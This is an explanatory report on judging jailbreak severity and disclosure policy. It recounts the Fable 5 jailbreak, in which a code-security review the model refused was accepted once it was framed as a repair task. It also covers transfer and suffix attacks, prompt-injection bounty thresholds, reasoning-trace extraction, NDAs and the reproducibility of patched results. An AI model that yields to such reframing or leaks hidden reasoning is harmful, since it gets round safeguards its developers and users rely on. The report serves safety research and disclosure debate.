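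A developer may also argue that an answer is harmless because it sounds dangerous but contains instructions that wouldn't work. Meade and colleagues acknowledged that they had measured whether answers were harmful, but not whether they were relevant or helpful. They also limited answers to 64 tokens, which leaves little room for useful instructions. A high success rate in such a test is evidence that a model failed to refuse, but weak evidence that an attacker would have learned anything.

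To judge how harmful an answer is, an expert has to read it in full or, if it is code, run it safely. The researcher may have good reasons not to publish the answers. Readers must then choose between the researcher's account and the developer's, unless someone independent has seen the material.

### The dispute over Claude Fable 5

In June 2026 a disagreement about the severity of one jailbreak led the US government to restrict a commercial AI model. Anthropic had released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards for public use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and was available only to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity.

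Researchers at Amazon then found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. No public account reports that they developed it on an open-weight model. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, founder Katie Moussouris describes them prompting Anthropic's models directly, so this is another comparison case.

Anthropic privately gave the research paper to Moussouris, who helped create Microsoft's first bug bounty. She believed she was the only outside expert to have read it. In an Atlantic article quoted by Willison (2026), she said that Anthropic was not paying her. By her account, the researchers collected open-source code with publicly known flaws and wrote new code with deliberate flaws. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems but complied when they presented the job as an ordinary repair task. After several manual steps, they had scripts for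 testing the repairs.

Amazon called government officials about its findings on the evening of Thursday 11 June, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). At least five other companies also contacted officials that evening or the next morning. Amazon had reportedly told Anthropic first, according to ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"*. It is unclear whether Amazon tested the model on its own initiative. Financial Express' *How an Amazon warning likely triggered US crackdown on Anthropic’s AI model* cites a Politico source who said the government had asked Amazon for feedback.

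The administration and Anthropic disagree about how much warning the company had. An official told Axios the administration spent hours early on Friday trying to persuade the company to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take down both models because of a "national security threat", and would not explain the threat.

At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received an export-control order that barred foreign nationals from using either model, even if they lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. The company could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. Willison (2026), in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, recorded that his access to Fable 5 ended at 9:59 p.m. Eastern time.

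### Anthropic's reply and the government's

Anthropic responded the same day in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It said the government had given it only verbal evidence of what Anthropic called a "narrow, non-universal jailbreak". It had also reviewed a report that it believed was the basis for the order. It argued that the flaws found in the demonstration were minor and already known, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without a jailbreak.

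Anthropic disputed the attack's severity, arguing that it was narrow and that it gave users nothing new. Anthropic calls a jailbreak narrow if it unlocks a specific behaviour and universal if it unlocks a wide range of dangerous behaviour. Testers had spent thousands of hours on Fable 5 before its release without finding a universal jailbreak. Anthropic also argued that every safeguard in the industry has narrow gaps, so treating them as grounds for a recall would essentially stop all companies from releasing new models.

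A source familiar with the administration's thinking gave Axios a different account, saying that Anthropic had shown a "lack of seriousness" and had dismissed the jailbreak as isolated. If the company had moved to fix the problem or pause access, the source said, "this would have never happened". The government also suspected that a group linked to China had already used the technique, according to Financial Express's summary of a Semafor report. It was unclear what evidence officials had, and Anthropic said they had never raised the matter with the company.

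Anthropic also seems to have judged the risk by what the technique had produced so far, while the administration was worried about the model behind the safeguards. One official told Axios that other models were not national security threats because none exceeded the level set by Mythos.

Amazon's researchers and Anthropic could both have been right. The researchers already knew about the flaws in their test code. They could therefore show that Fable 5 had done something it was supposed to refuse, but not how much of Mythos's ability the same technique might unlock. To learn that, someone would have to try the technique on flaws that weaker models cannot find. Anthropic later wrote that the technique "did not expose any unique Mythos-level cyber capabilities", but its public account does not describe such a test.

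Moussouris went further than Anthropic, arguing that the researchers had not bypassed a guardrail because finding a bug, fixing it and testing the repair is what defenders need from AI. But Fable 5 had refused one form of the request and accepted another with much the same purpose, so the safeguard was inconsistent even if it should never have blocked the task.

### The comparison with other models

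On 30 June, Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) added that, in one case in the report, Fable 5 had also written code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic's first statement, on 12 June, had left out this detail, the one most likely to worry a reader. Moussouris's description of scripts for testing repairs may refer to the same code, because one way to test a repair is to try the attack it should stop.

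Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models and found that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, among others, could identify the same flaws as Fable 5. It tried eight models on the exploit demonstration, and all of them could reproduce it, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

Kimi K2.7 is the most important of these models for the severity objection. The newsletter writer aicentral reports in *Investor and Informant* that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K2.7-Code under an open licence. If this is the model Anthropic tested, anyone can keep a copy, and neither Moonshot nor a government can patch or recall it, whereas OpenAI could at least try to block the same behaviour in GPT-5.5. But according to aicentral, Moonshot released the model within a day of the export-control order, so it would not have been available when officials made their decision.

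The comparison supports Anthropic's claim about the particular flaws in the report. But Anthropic ran the tests itself and did not publish the test cases, so an outsider without Amazon's report cannot repeat them.

### The new classifier and the return of Fable 5

Although Anthropic considered the risk minor, it also trained a new classifier that it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic publicly linked the change to Amazon's findings, so this was not a silent patch.

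The 99% figure comes from Anthropic and applies to "the specific technique described in the Amazon report". The announcement doesn't give the number of attempts or a separate rate for variants, so the figure is evidence only about the reported technique, although Peng and colleagues showed with their defence that a classifier can do well on variants too. Researchers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also tested the old and new safeguards. In Anthropic's summary, they found both "extraordinarily strong".

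Moussouris had written that the behaviour "cannot meaningfully be fixed" without weakening the model for defenders. Anthropic blocked the technique but acknowledged that the classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, so she was right about at least some of the drawbacks.

When the classifier blocks a request, the system notifies the user and sends the request to Opus 4.8 instead. Anthropic found in its own tests that Opus 4.8 could identify the same flaws and write the same exploit demonstration, so a user might still get a similar answer from the older model. That is acceptable if the task is harmless, as Anthropic maintains, but in that case the classifier does little to reduce the risk.

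The government approved access to Mythos 5 for some US organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned on 1 July. The government lifted the controls only after Anthropic had strengthened the safeguards, so the decision doesn't show who was right about the severity. Officials may have accepted the comparison with other models, or they may have wanted the stronger safeguards first.

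### A scale for severity

Anthropic argued that developers and governments had no agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak is. After Fable 5 returned, it published an early draft of a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The draft covers only cybersecurity and scores a jailbreak on four criteria. Anthropic also opened a programme for reporting such jailbreaks.

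| Criterion | What it measures | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Other available tools or models can do the same | It produces expert-level results or greatly speeds up experts |
| Breadth | How many targets, tasks or kinds of attack it works on | It works on a single flaw | It works on many kinds of flaw or attack |
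| Ease of weaponization | How much effort it takes to turn the known technique into a working attack | It needs skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | It takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | It is already public |

The scores lead to one of five levels: CJS-0 (none, or informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below. If *g* is the score for capability gain, *b* for breadth, *e* for ease of weaponization and *d* for discoverability, then

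$$\text{initial level} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } g = 0 \\ f(g+b+e+d) & \text{if } g > 0 \end{cases}$$

where *f* converts the total into a level. The result is a minimum, which assessors can raise but not lower. They might raise it if the jailbreak has already revealed a serious new flaw in widely used software, if the developer has no quick way to stop it, or if it becomes more dangerous in combination with other findings.

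Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in a widely used piece of logging software that became public in December 2021. Imagine a jailbreak that gets a model to find this flaw:

1. In December 2021, assume that no other model or tool could find it. The capability gain is above zero, so the other three criteria count too, and the jailbreak receives a more severe rating.
2. Today, the flaw is well known and every scanner detects it. The capability gain is zero, so scoring stops at CJS-0, however easy or well known the jailbreak is.

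The model behaves the same way in both cases, but the tools available to attackers have changed. A severity score therefore needs a date, just as a direct test of a closed model does.

The same rule would settle most of the Fable 5 dispute at the first step. If Anthropic's comparison is correct and complete, the capability gain is zero and the jailbreak is CJS-0, even though Moussouris found that the technique was easy, according to Fortune (2026), and the press had described it. If the technique could also unlock abilities that only Mythos has, the gain is above zero, and the technique's ease and publicity would both raise the CJS level.

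### Choosing the comparison

It makes sense to compare a jailbreak with what attackers can already do. If they can get the same result another way, blocking the jailbreak on one closed model inconveniences legitimate users and barely slows attackers down. But if every company uses its competitors' models as the baseline, each can call a jailbreak of its own model harmless because the others allow the same thing, and none has much reason to fix the problem.

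Open-weight models are a firmer basis for comparison, since nobody can withdraw all the copies. An attacker using a transfer attack already has one such model, the surrogate, and can remove its safety training, so they need the closed model only for tasks the surrogate can't do. A jailbreak that gets the closed model to write an insult or explain a well-known scam gives that attacker almost nothing. The same jailbreak could be very serious if the closed model is far better than the surrogate at finding software flaws. Anyone who disputes an attack's severity on these grounds should therefore compare the two models on the harmful task itself, rather than just claim that "similar models exist".

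A jailbreak's discoverability score is also higher if the researcher publishes it than if they keep it secret, which creates an awkward incentive. The difference is reasonable for deciding how urgently a developer needs to act, but a developer could also use the higher score to blame the researcher for the danger. For a transfer attack with public code, such as the one from 2023, keeping one particular input secret may protect less than the score implies.

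### Who should apply the scale

The draft does not specify who outside the developer would score a jailbreak, or who would decide to raise a level. A developer is well placed to give a first score because it can run the attack with its safeguards on and off, check its logs for earlier use and act quickly. But it also has an interest in a low score, and under the draft's rules it can end the calculation before considering the other criteria if it finds no capability gain.

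The other candidates have interests too. A researcher may want a finding to look important. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic, reported the jailbreak, and is now helping to write the scale. Governments may know about threats they can't disclose, but on 12 June the US government ordered the restrictions without giving Anthropic specific details of its concern. CAISI has the technical staff to test safeguards, but it is part of the Department of Commerce, which imposed the controls.

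Under a reasonable arrangement, the developer would quickly publish a provisional score and name the models it used for comparison. A body with no stake in the company or the government's decision would then check the capability gain, using the full report and some harder test cases. It could keep the jailbreak secret while publishing the score, the date and its reasons. The developer could block the attack before this review was finished, but it would need to preserve the original system so that the reviewers could test what the researcher had tested.

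## Bug bounties and confidentiality agreements

A developer with a bug bounty programme already privately scores the flaws that outsiders report. OpenAI launched its first programme in April 2023 and invited reports of "vulnerabilities, bugs, or security flaws". Fortune (2023) reported a maximum reward of $20,000. People who jailbroke ChatGPT were not eligible for a reward and had to use a separate feedback form.

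In the programme's early rules on Bugcrowd, the platform that hosts it, OpenAI gave the reason that model-safety issues are "not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed" and often take substantial research to address. This is partly right, because a bounty works best for a flaw that engineers can reproduce and repair, and the weakness behind a jailbreak may survive a fix. But a report can lead to quick action, as when OpenAI blocked Dropbox's variant of the repeated-word attack within five days.

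A developer can also treat jailbreaks as discrete problems by defining in advance what counts as one. OpenAI's *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) challenged selected researchers to find a single prompt that would get ChatGPT's agent to answer ten questions on biological and chemical hazards. Two years earlier, the company had called such problems a poor fit for a bounty.

### From submission to publication

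Each step of a bounty affects what the public eventually learns.

| Step | What happens | Effect on publication |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | The developer lists the products and flaws it will pay for | An excluded finding escapes the bounty's confidentiality rules but may get no reply |
| Admission | The developer accepts everyone, or selects applicants who may have to sign an NDA | Those who sign give up some freedom to publish, and those who refuse stay outside |
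| Submission | The researcher sends the attack with evidence that it works | A report that misses a required success rate may go no further |
| Grading | The developer decides whether the flaw is real, new and serious | A rejected finding may stay confidential although nobody fixes it |
| Payment | The developer pays according to the grade | A researcher who hopes for more work has a reason to keep quiet |
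| Permission to publish | The developer agrees to a date, or refuses | Without a time limit, the finding can stay private for good |

OpenAI launched a public Safety Bug Bounty in March for risks that don't qualify as conventional security flaws (OpenAI, 2026). Jailbreaks remain out of scope, although the company may reward other flaws case by case if they lead directly to user harm and have a "discrete" remedy. The program accepts prompt injections that hijack a user's agent, but only if they work at least half the time.

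That threshold keeps engineers from spending time on flukes. It also excludes some dangerous attacks, because an attacker can try an unreliable attack on many people. If a malicious email hijacks an agent 20% of the time and reaches 1,000 users' agents, it will hijack about 200 of them. Imprompter, which Fu and colleagues developed on open-weight models, succeeded 80% of the time on Le Chat, so it would have met a 50% threshold. The 2023 suffix attack, also developed on open-weight models, would have been out of scope however often it worked.

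Under the early Bugcrowd rules, OpenAI could change a flaw's priority and reward at its "sole discretion", though it promised a detailed explanation for any downgrade. It promised credit only to the first person to report a flaw that led to a change in code or configuration. A researcher whose report OpenAI chose not to act on would get no credit, and still had to keep the details confidential until the security team authorised their release. The team aimed to do that within 90 days, but OpenAI kept the final decision.

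TechTarget's *OpenAI launches bug bounty program with Bugcrowd* described the rules more starkly, as a ban on disclosing submitted flaws, and noted that non-disclosure agreements let vendors patch silently. Katie Moussouris, who later reviewed the Fable 5 report, told TechTarget that "any issues they choose not to fix could still pose a significant risk".

Conventional security flaws are now more likely to be recorded publicly. In its CVE policy, OpenAI promises a public page of confirmed CVEs with links to advisories, and credit for reporters who want it. It makes no comparable promise for its jailbreak bounty.

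### What five developers accept

In July 2026 OpenAI (2026) turned its bounty for biological jailbreaks into an ongoing private programme and doubled the top reward to $50,000. Applicants give their name, affiliation and experience, and sign an NDA if OpenAI accepts them. In the spring round, the NDA covered all "prompts, completions, findings, and communications", according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026). That round offered $25,000 to the first person whose single prompt got GPT-5.5 to answer five questions without triggering moderation.

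Anthropic runs two programmes with very different terms, one for jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons and one for cybersecurity jailbreaks of Fable 5. The table takes the terms of both, and the scope of programmes at Google, Meta and SpaceXAI, from Barton-Cooper and Gleave. It takes Anthropic's 2025 reward from DIGIT and OpenAI's security rewards from Help Net Security's *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (2026).

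| Programme | Do jailbreaks count? | Top payment | Confidentiality | May the finder tell other vendors? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, security | No, under the early rules | $100,000, or $172,000 with bonuses | Under the early rules, until OpenAI authorises release | Only after release, on a plain reading |
| OpenAI, safety | No, with possible exceptions for other flaws | OpenAI's launch announcement gives no figure | Same basic rules as the security programme | Same |
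| OpenAI, biology | Yes, if universal | $50,000 | NDA | Unclear |
| Anthropic, CBRN | Yes | $25,000 in 2025 | NDA, even after a fix | Unclear |
| Anthropic, cyber (Fable 5) | Yes | Nothing | No NDA, but Anthropic and the finder coordinate timing | Yes |
| Google | No | Nothing for jailbreaks | No jailbreak programme to impose an NDA | No bounty rule against it |
| Meta | No | Nothing for jailbreaks | Same as Google | Same as Google |
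| SpaceXAI | No | Nothing for jailbreaks | Same as Google | Same as Google |

Average payments are much lower than the top ones. DIGIT reported in spring 2026 that the security bounty's average payout over three months was $590.95, and that the first two awards from the safety bounty averaged $500. OpenAI has since raised its security rewards. According to Help Net Security, the midpoints of the reward ranges for medium, high and critical flaws more than quadrupled on average.

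The scope of a programme also depends on what a company wants to keep secret. OpenAI's safety bounty covers leaks of proprietary information about its models' reasoning. Anthropic, which publishes its system prompts, does not try to stop Claude from revealing them.

### The August 2026 critique

Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that researchers who find jailbreaks lack good channels for reporting them. They say the existing channels can silence researchers indefinitely and that developers grade the reports using private rubrics.

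They slightly overstate the lack of reporting channels. They write that a researcher whom OpenAI and Anthropic have not accepted, or who won't sign an NDA, has "nowhere to safely disclose" a CBRN jailbreak directly to the developers. Yet Anthropic's disclosure policy invites emailed reports of jailbreaks, and OpenAI has a form for problems with model behaviour. Their evidence better supports the claim that nobody can count on a reply. When they tried the reporting tools in Google's product, they found a thumbs-down button that gave no acknowledgement and a legal complaint form with a warning that Google might take no action. Neither had a place to describe how a jailbreak worked.

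Their complaint about NDAs is stronger. Their quotation of OpenAI's terms matches the company's application page. The terms they quote from Anthropic's programme bar participants from disclosing "any jailbreaks/vulnerabilities (even resolved ones)" outside it without express consent. Neither quoted passage sets an end date. Conventional coordinated disclosure, by contrast, lets a researcher warn other affected companies during the agreed delay.

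A finding that one developer treats as top severity might barely interest another. Developers also like to advertise that their models withstood outside testing, so confirming a universal jailbreak does some harm to their reputation. Grading in OpenAI's biological challenge is clearer than in most because there is a fixed number of questions, but OpenAI still decides whether an answer counts.

They also suggest that companies may leave reports unacknowledged for fear that a written record would help someone sue them. The evidence for this is thin. They cite OpenAI's support, later withdrawn, for a bill limiting liability for mass harm from AI, as well as a warning from legal scholars. This is evidence that OpenAI worries about liability, but not that any company has ignored a jailbreak report for that reason.

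Both men would probably benefit from the paid channels, public credit and outside specialists they call for. Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests unreleased models for OpenAI and other developers. Barton-Cooper, who wrote in a personal capacity, finds universal jailbreaks, and xAI did not answer his report. But Gleave also takes some risk by criticising developers, because FAR.AI depends on them for access to unreleased models. Their interests are a reason for caution about their guesses at companies' motives, but matter little for what an NDA says.

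Their proposals are fairly modest. NDAs would continue to cover harmful outputs and full prompts, but researchers could describe their work in general terms after a fix or a set period, and could tell governments and other affected vendors. Developers would publish their grading rubrics and ideally let an independent expert hear appeals. Programmes would run all year and cover many kinds of harm. OpenAI's July change had already introduced a year-round programme, but only for biology.

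### What has to stay secret after a fix

Developers have a good reason for requiring confidentiality. A researcher who proves that a model will explain how to make a weapon may end up with the instructions. Fixing the model doesn't make those instructions less dangerous, so an NDA can reasonably cover them forever. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept this, so the disagreement is only about the other things a researcher knows.

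| Information | Before a fix | After a fix |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | Keep secret | Keep secret, because the fix doesn't affect them |
| Exact prompt | Tell affected vendors | Keep secret while it or close variants still work anywhere |
| General method | Tell affected vendors | Publish once they have had a fair chance to respond |
| Model, dates and severity | Tell affected vendors and, in serious cases, governments | Publish |

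An NDA that covers "all prompts, completions, findings, and communications" applies equally to all four rows. OpenAI may have a practical reason for some of this breadth, because a participant who published the questions in its predefined challenge could spoil them for later rounds. But OpenAI could protect the questions and still let participants say they had answered them all.

An attacker would learn little from a bare notice that OpenAI had fixed a universal biological jailbreak in GPT-5.5, because OpenAI's public offer of $50,000 for such a jailbreak already suggests that the company thinks one is possible. This is a reply to developers who might object that even a bare notice attracts attackers.

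Google said that jailbreaks need long-term, cross-disciplinary work when explaining where people should report them, and did not offer this as a defence of NDAs. Other developers could still use the argument to ask for more time before an attack is published. If a proper repair takes a year, publishing the method after 90 days may be too soon. But users would be exposed during that year, which makes it more important to give them some warning. The argument can therefore justify a longer delay with an end date, but not silence after the repair is finished.

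Variants of a jailbreak may still work after a fix, so a developer may keep the prompt and method private for longer. It can still disclose that the jailbreak existed and say that the fix is partial.

### Anthropic's programme for Fable 5

Anthropic's HackerOne programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 comes much closer to what is called for in the critique, because it requires no NDA and lets researchers publish after coordinating the timing with Anthropic.

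Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference between Anthropic's two programmes to outside pressure rather than the severity of the risk. The timing fits their explanation, since Anthropic opened the cyber programme after the government's restrictions on Fable 5. But the subject matter could also explain part of the difference. Cybersecurity has a long tradition of publishing flaws so that defenders can repair them, and Anthropic cites that tradition in explaining its safeguards. Defenders gain much less from reading a method for extracting weapons instructions.

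Researchers who choose openness forgo possible income, because Anthropic pays nothing for these reports. Someone able to break both companies' safeguards could instead spend the time on OpenAI's biological challenge and perhaps earn $50,000, but would have to keep the findings confidential. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, Anthropic has warned that without legitimate, well-paid channels, a malicious person who finds a jailbreak may sell it on the black market. Anthropic's cyber programme does little to reduce that risk.

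The requirement to coordinate timing could also delay publication. If Anthropic kept asking for more time, a cooperative researcher might wait almost as long to publish as one who had signed an NDA. A fixed maximum delay would prevent this.

### What researchers heard back

Formal rules don't show how a company treats an actual report. In *Arbitrary Cipher Attacks Against Large Language Models Do Not Require Fine-Tuning*, Rivasseau (2026) described what happened when he reported one jailbreak to three companies. He attacked the closed models directly, without an open-weight surrogate, so the case serves only as a comparison.

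| Company | How he reported | What he heard |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Emails to its user-safety address in April and on 20 May 2026, then messages to individual researchers | No meaningful reply by email; one researcher took a detailed report and promised to pass it on |
| OpenAI | A content-report form on 20 May | Substantive replies within days, thanks, and word that the responsible teams had the findings |
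| Google | The reporting tool in Gemini, twice on 20 May | Nothing |

Anthropic's written policy is the most welcoming of the three, but OpenAI responded better, outside its bounty programmes. This is one researcher's experience with one attack, but it is consistent with the critique in that Google's tool produced no answer and Anthropic was reached through personal contacts after the official address had failed.

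Rivasseau noticed that by 5 June, 16 days after his reports to Google, a preview version of Gemini 3 Flash was giving shorter and less detailed harmful answers. The timing is the only evidence that this was a silent patch, and Google may have changed the model for another reason. On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5, which no longer allowed a setting that the attack relied on. Rivasseau had recommended that change and wrote that he "would like to believe" his report had played a role, though he also acknowledged a general trend toward such changes. Since Fable 5 was a new product with a new name, the change would not count as a silent patch even if his report had caused it.

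A case from October 2026 went much more smoothly, though it too is only a comparison. *Stealing OpenAI Reasoning Traces via Compaction Smuggling* (Becker, 2026) describes a flaw in OpenAI's API that exposed its models' normally hidden reasoning. The flaw was in the API's design, and nobody used open weights to find it. Researchers at Xint, a company that sells tools for finding software flaws, discovered it in August. OpenAI confirmed it, deployed a fix on 23 October and paid them $6,000. Becker published a detailed account on 26 October.

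Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Compaction Flaw Exposed AI Reasoning to Researchers* noted that OpenAI had not publicly described the fix. The patch was therefore silent for three days, until Xint announced it. The case is good evidence that a company can pay for a finding without keeping it quiet for months. It was also an easier case than a biological jailbreak, because the leaked reasoning could help competitors train models but would not help anyone build a weapon, and OpenAI's safety bounty explicitly covers leaks of this kind.

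In May, Cryptography Engineering's *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning* (2026) examined how companies' APIs handle hidden reasoning. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs*, by Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues, built on that work with an attack that affected Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The companies responded with mitigations, and Xint later found a way past OpenAI's. If the first two findings had stayed under NDAs, Xint might never have looked at hidden reasoning, and OpenAI might not have learned that its August fix was incomplete. Attackers could also read these publications. OpenAI said in September that it had disrupted an attempt to extract hidden reasoning from its models, though it is unclear whether those responsible used a published method.

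### One attack, three vendors

Suppose a researcher uses an open-weight model to develop a universal jailbreak for questions about biological weapons. She tries it on closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and it works on all three. OpenAI has accepted her into its private programme, so she signs the NDA and submits the jailbreak there first. If the agreement resembles the terms of the spring round, her position is roughly this:

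| Whom she wants to tell | May she? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes | It runs the programme |
| Anthropic | Unclear | The NDA covers prompts and findings, but she tested Claude separately |
| Google | Unclear | The same problem, with no proper channel for describing the method |
| The open-weight model's developer | Unclear | She found the attack on its model, but the prompt is the one she gave OpenAI |
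| A government body | Probably not without consent | Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that these NDAs prevent it |
| Customers and the public | Not without consent | The agreement covers her findings, with no stated end date |

The uncertainty arises because the same prompt is evidence about several companies' products. Her record of Claude's answers has nothing to do with OpenAI, but she can't explain it to Anthropic without revealing the prompt. Many NDAs exempt information that a person had before signing. OpenAI's one-line summary doesn't include such an exemption, so she would have to study the full agreement and might need a lawyer. Asking OpenAI for written permission would be safer, but Claude and Gemini may remain vulnerable until it replies.

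OpenAI could warn the other companies itself. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has brokered an information-sharing agreement among members including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Using the agreement could be the fastest way to warn them, and it would keep the prompt among people equipped to handle it. But the researcher might never learn whether OpenAI had passed the warning on. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want figures on how much companies use the agreement, which would at least show whether such warnings are routine.

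A researcher could avoid much of the problem by telling every affected developer before she signs a confidentiality agreement. But another participant might submit a winning prompt first, and the spring round reserved its main prize for the first success. OpenAI mostly avoids this problem when it finds flaws in other companies' software. Under its policy for such cases, it "generally will not participate in Bug Bounty programs" and prefers to write to a vendor's security team or report privately on GitHub.

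A flaw can get fixed much sooner when the researcher who found it is free to tell everyone. Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper* describes reporting one data leak to both OpenAI and Microsoft in early 2023, before OpenAI had a bounty. OpenAI showed little interest in fixing ChatGPT at the time, but Microsoft fixed Bing Chat in May. If an agreement with OpenAI had barred the researcher from telling Microsoft, Bing's users might have waited much longer for a fix.

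An NDA also protects less than it seems to when the attack was found using an open-weight model, because others can run a similar search and have no agreement with OpenAI to keep the results secret. In this example, the NDA could prevent the researcher from warning Anthropic and Google while doing little to stop an attacker from finding the same weakness.

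## Why a patched result can no longer be repeated

When a researcher reports a jailbreak, waits for the fix and then publishes, readers can no longer use the system the paper describes. They can try the attack on the current system with the same name, and if it fails, they learn something about that version. How much they learn about the original finding depends on what changed in between, which usually only the developer knows.

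### The parts of a result

The statement "The attack works on GPT-4" leaves out most of what a second tester would need to repeat the result. A complete result has six parts, some much easier to recreate than others.

| Part | What it includes | Can a later tester recreate it? |
|---|---|---|
| Attack | The exact input, or the code that produced it | Yes, if the researcher published it |
| System | The weights, system prompt, classifiers, router, and the app or API in front of them | Yes for an open-weight model run locally; for a closed one, only the developer might |
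| Settings | Temperature, length limits and other options | Usually, if the developer still offers them |
| Date | When each attempt took place | No |
| Trials | The number of requests, and of attempts at each | Yes, if the researcher gave the numbers |
| Judging rule | What counts as success, and who or what decides | Mostly, unless the judge is a closed model that has changed too |

Part of a transfer attack experiment can still be repeated after a patch. Anyone can download Vicuna and rerun the 2023 suffix search, because nobody can patch the copies already in circulation. But only OpenAI could retest the suffixes on the GPT-4 system it ran in July 2023, and only if it kept the whole system. The GPT-4 success rate is therefore a snapshot result, meaning a finding about a hosted system on one date that outsiders can no longer test on the same system.

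The rule used to judge answers can determine whether a model appears to have improved or declined. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, gave 50 programming problems to the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. The share of answers that ran and passed the tests exactly as written fell from 52% in March to 10% in June. The June version had started adding formatting marks around its code, and with these removed, the share instead rose from 52% to 70%. A jailbreak test that looks for a fixed opening phrase could be misleading in the same way if a model changed only how it begins its answers.

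### Three claims that sound alike

A headline saying that a suffix breaks GPT-4 could mean that the suffix worked when the researchers tried it, that it still works today, or that this type of attack works in general. A patch affects each of these claims differently.

| Claim | Evidence for it | After a filter blocks the exploit | After a fix removes the weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The attack worked then | Dated records of the original test | Still true, but hard to recheck | Still true, but hard to recheck |
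| The attack works now | A test on the current product | False | False |
| Attacks of this class work | New attacks on the same weakness | Possibly still true | False for this system, perhaps true for others |

The companies apparently blocked the strings published with the 2023 suffix attack. That did not change what happened in July 2023, but it made the claim that those strings still work false. Kolter's new strings still worked, so the claim about the class of attack was still true. In *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, the same search still worked on GPT-3.5 but hardly ever on Claude Sonnet 4, so a claim about the class also has to specify a model and a date.

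### Papers that do not identify the model

To check the claim about the past, a reader has to know which system the researchers tested. Evertz and colleagues found that 53 of the 72 security papers they reviewed (73.6%) gave too little detail to identify the model, and another nine had the same problem in part of their work. None of these papers discussed the problem.

Leaving out the exact model version matters because versions that share a general name can behave very differently. In the secret-key test by Evertz and colleagues, the success rate differed more than threefold between two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo and about tenfold across three versions of GPT-4o (0.10% to 1.01%). Someone trying to confirm a published rate for "GPT-3.5 Turbo" could therefore get a result that differs by a factor of three just because they tested a different version.

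The researchers also rebuilt a published method for detecting hate speech. The original paper had named its model only as GPT-4. One GPT-4 version caught 82% of the hateful posts and a later one caught 41%. GPT-4.1, which a reader might also have assumed was the model used, caught 62%. The researchers acknowledged that better prompts might narrow these gaps, but someone repeating the work would not know to change the prompts.

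Open-weight models have this problem too, though it is easier to solve. Microsoft updated its small open model Phi-3 mini without renaming it, and the update greatly improved its scores. Microsoft published results for both versions and identified the change in the model's public history, so a tester who knows which version a paper used can go back to it.

A paper that omits the model version can still be right, but a failed attempt to repeat its result is almost impossible to interpret, because the tester may have attacked a different model.

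### One jailbreak in March and June 2023

When researchers name the model version, they can measure how much an attack's success depends on it. Chen and colleagues added a hand-written jailbreak, then the most popular on a public website, to 100 sensitive questions. They set the temperature low to reduce randomness and labelled by hand whether each response was a direct answer. The jailbreak did not come from an open-weight model, so the study is only a point of comparison for transfer attacks.

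| Model | Plain question, March | Plain question, June | With jailbreak, March | With jailbreak, June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 21% | 5% | 78% | 31% |
| GPT-3.5 | 2% | 8% | 100% | 96% |

The fall from 78% to 31% on GPT-4 is far too large to be chance, while the change from 100% to 96% on GPT-3.5 could be. Chen and colleagues thought OpenAI had probably added a stronger safety layer to GPT-4, but they could see only the model's answers. OpenAI may have trained the June version against this well-known jailbreak, or made it more cautious in general. The fall on plain questions suggests general caution was at least part of the reason.

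The study also measured how much the answers changed through randomness alone. It put a long list of survey questions to each version of GPT-3.5 twice. The two runs disagreed on 2.8% of answers for the March version and 7.0% for the June version, while 27% of answers differed between the versions. Without the repeat runs, a reader could not have told how much of the 27% was noise.

A model's individual answers can also change more than its average score does. On a medical exam, GPT-4's accuracy fell by only about four percentage points between the versions, but 12.2% of its answers changed. Two jailbreak tests with the same success rate could likewise have succeeded on quite different requests.

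These comparisons were possible because OpenAI still offered both dated versions. In 2025, Evertz and colleagues tested every version of the models they could get, which included GPT-4 from March and June 2023 but not GPT-3.5 from either month. Researchers could therefore still rerun the GPT-4 half of the jailbreak comparison, at least on models with the same names, but not the GPT-3.5 half.

### What a dated version leaves open

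A developer can point a general model name at a new version at any time. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a study by Kirgis and colleagues that tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under one such name. By the second test, the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. Someone who failed to reproduce the first result at that point could easily have blamed the researchers.

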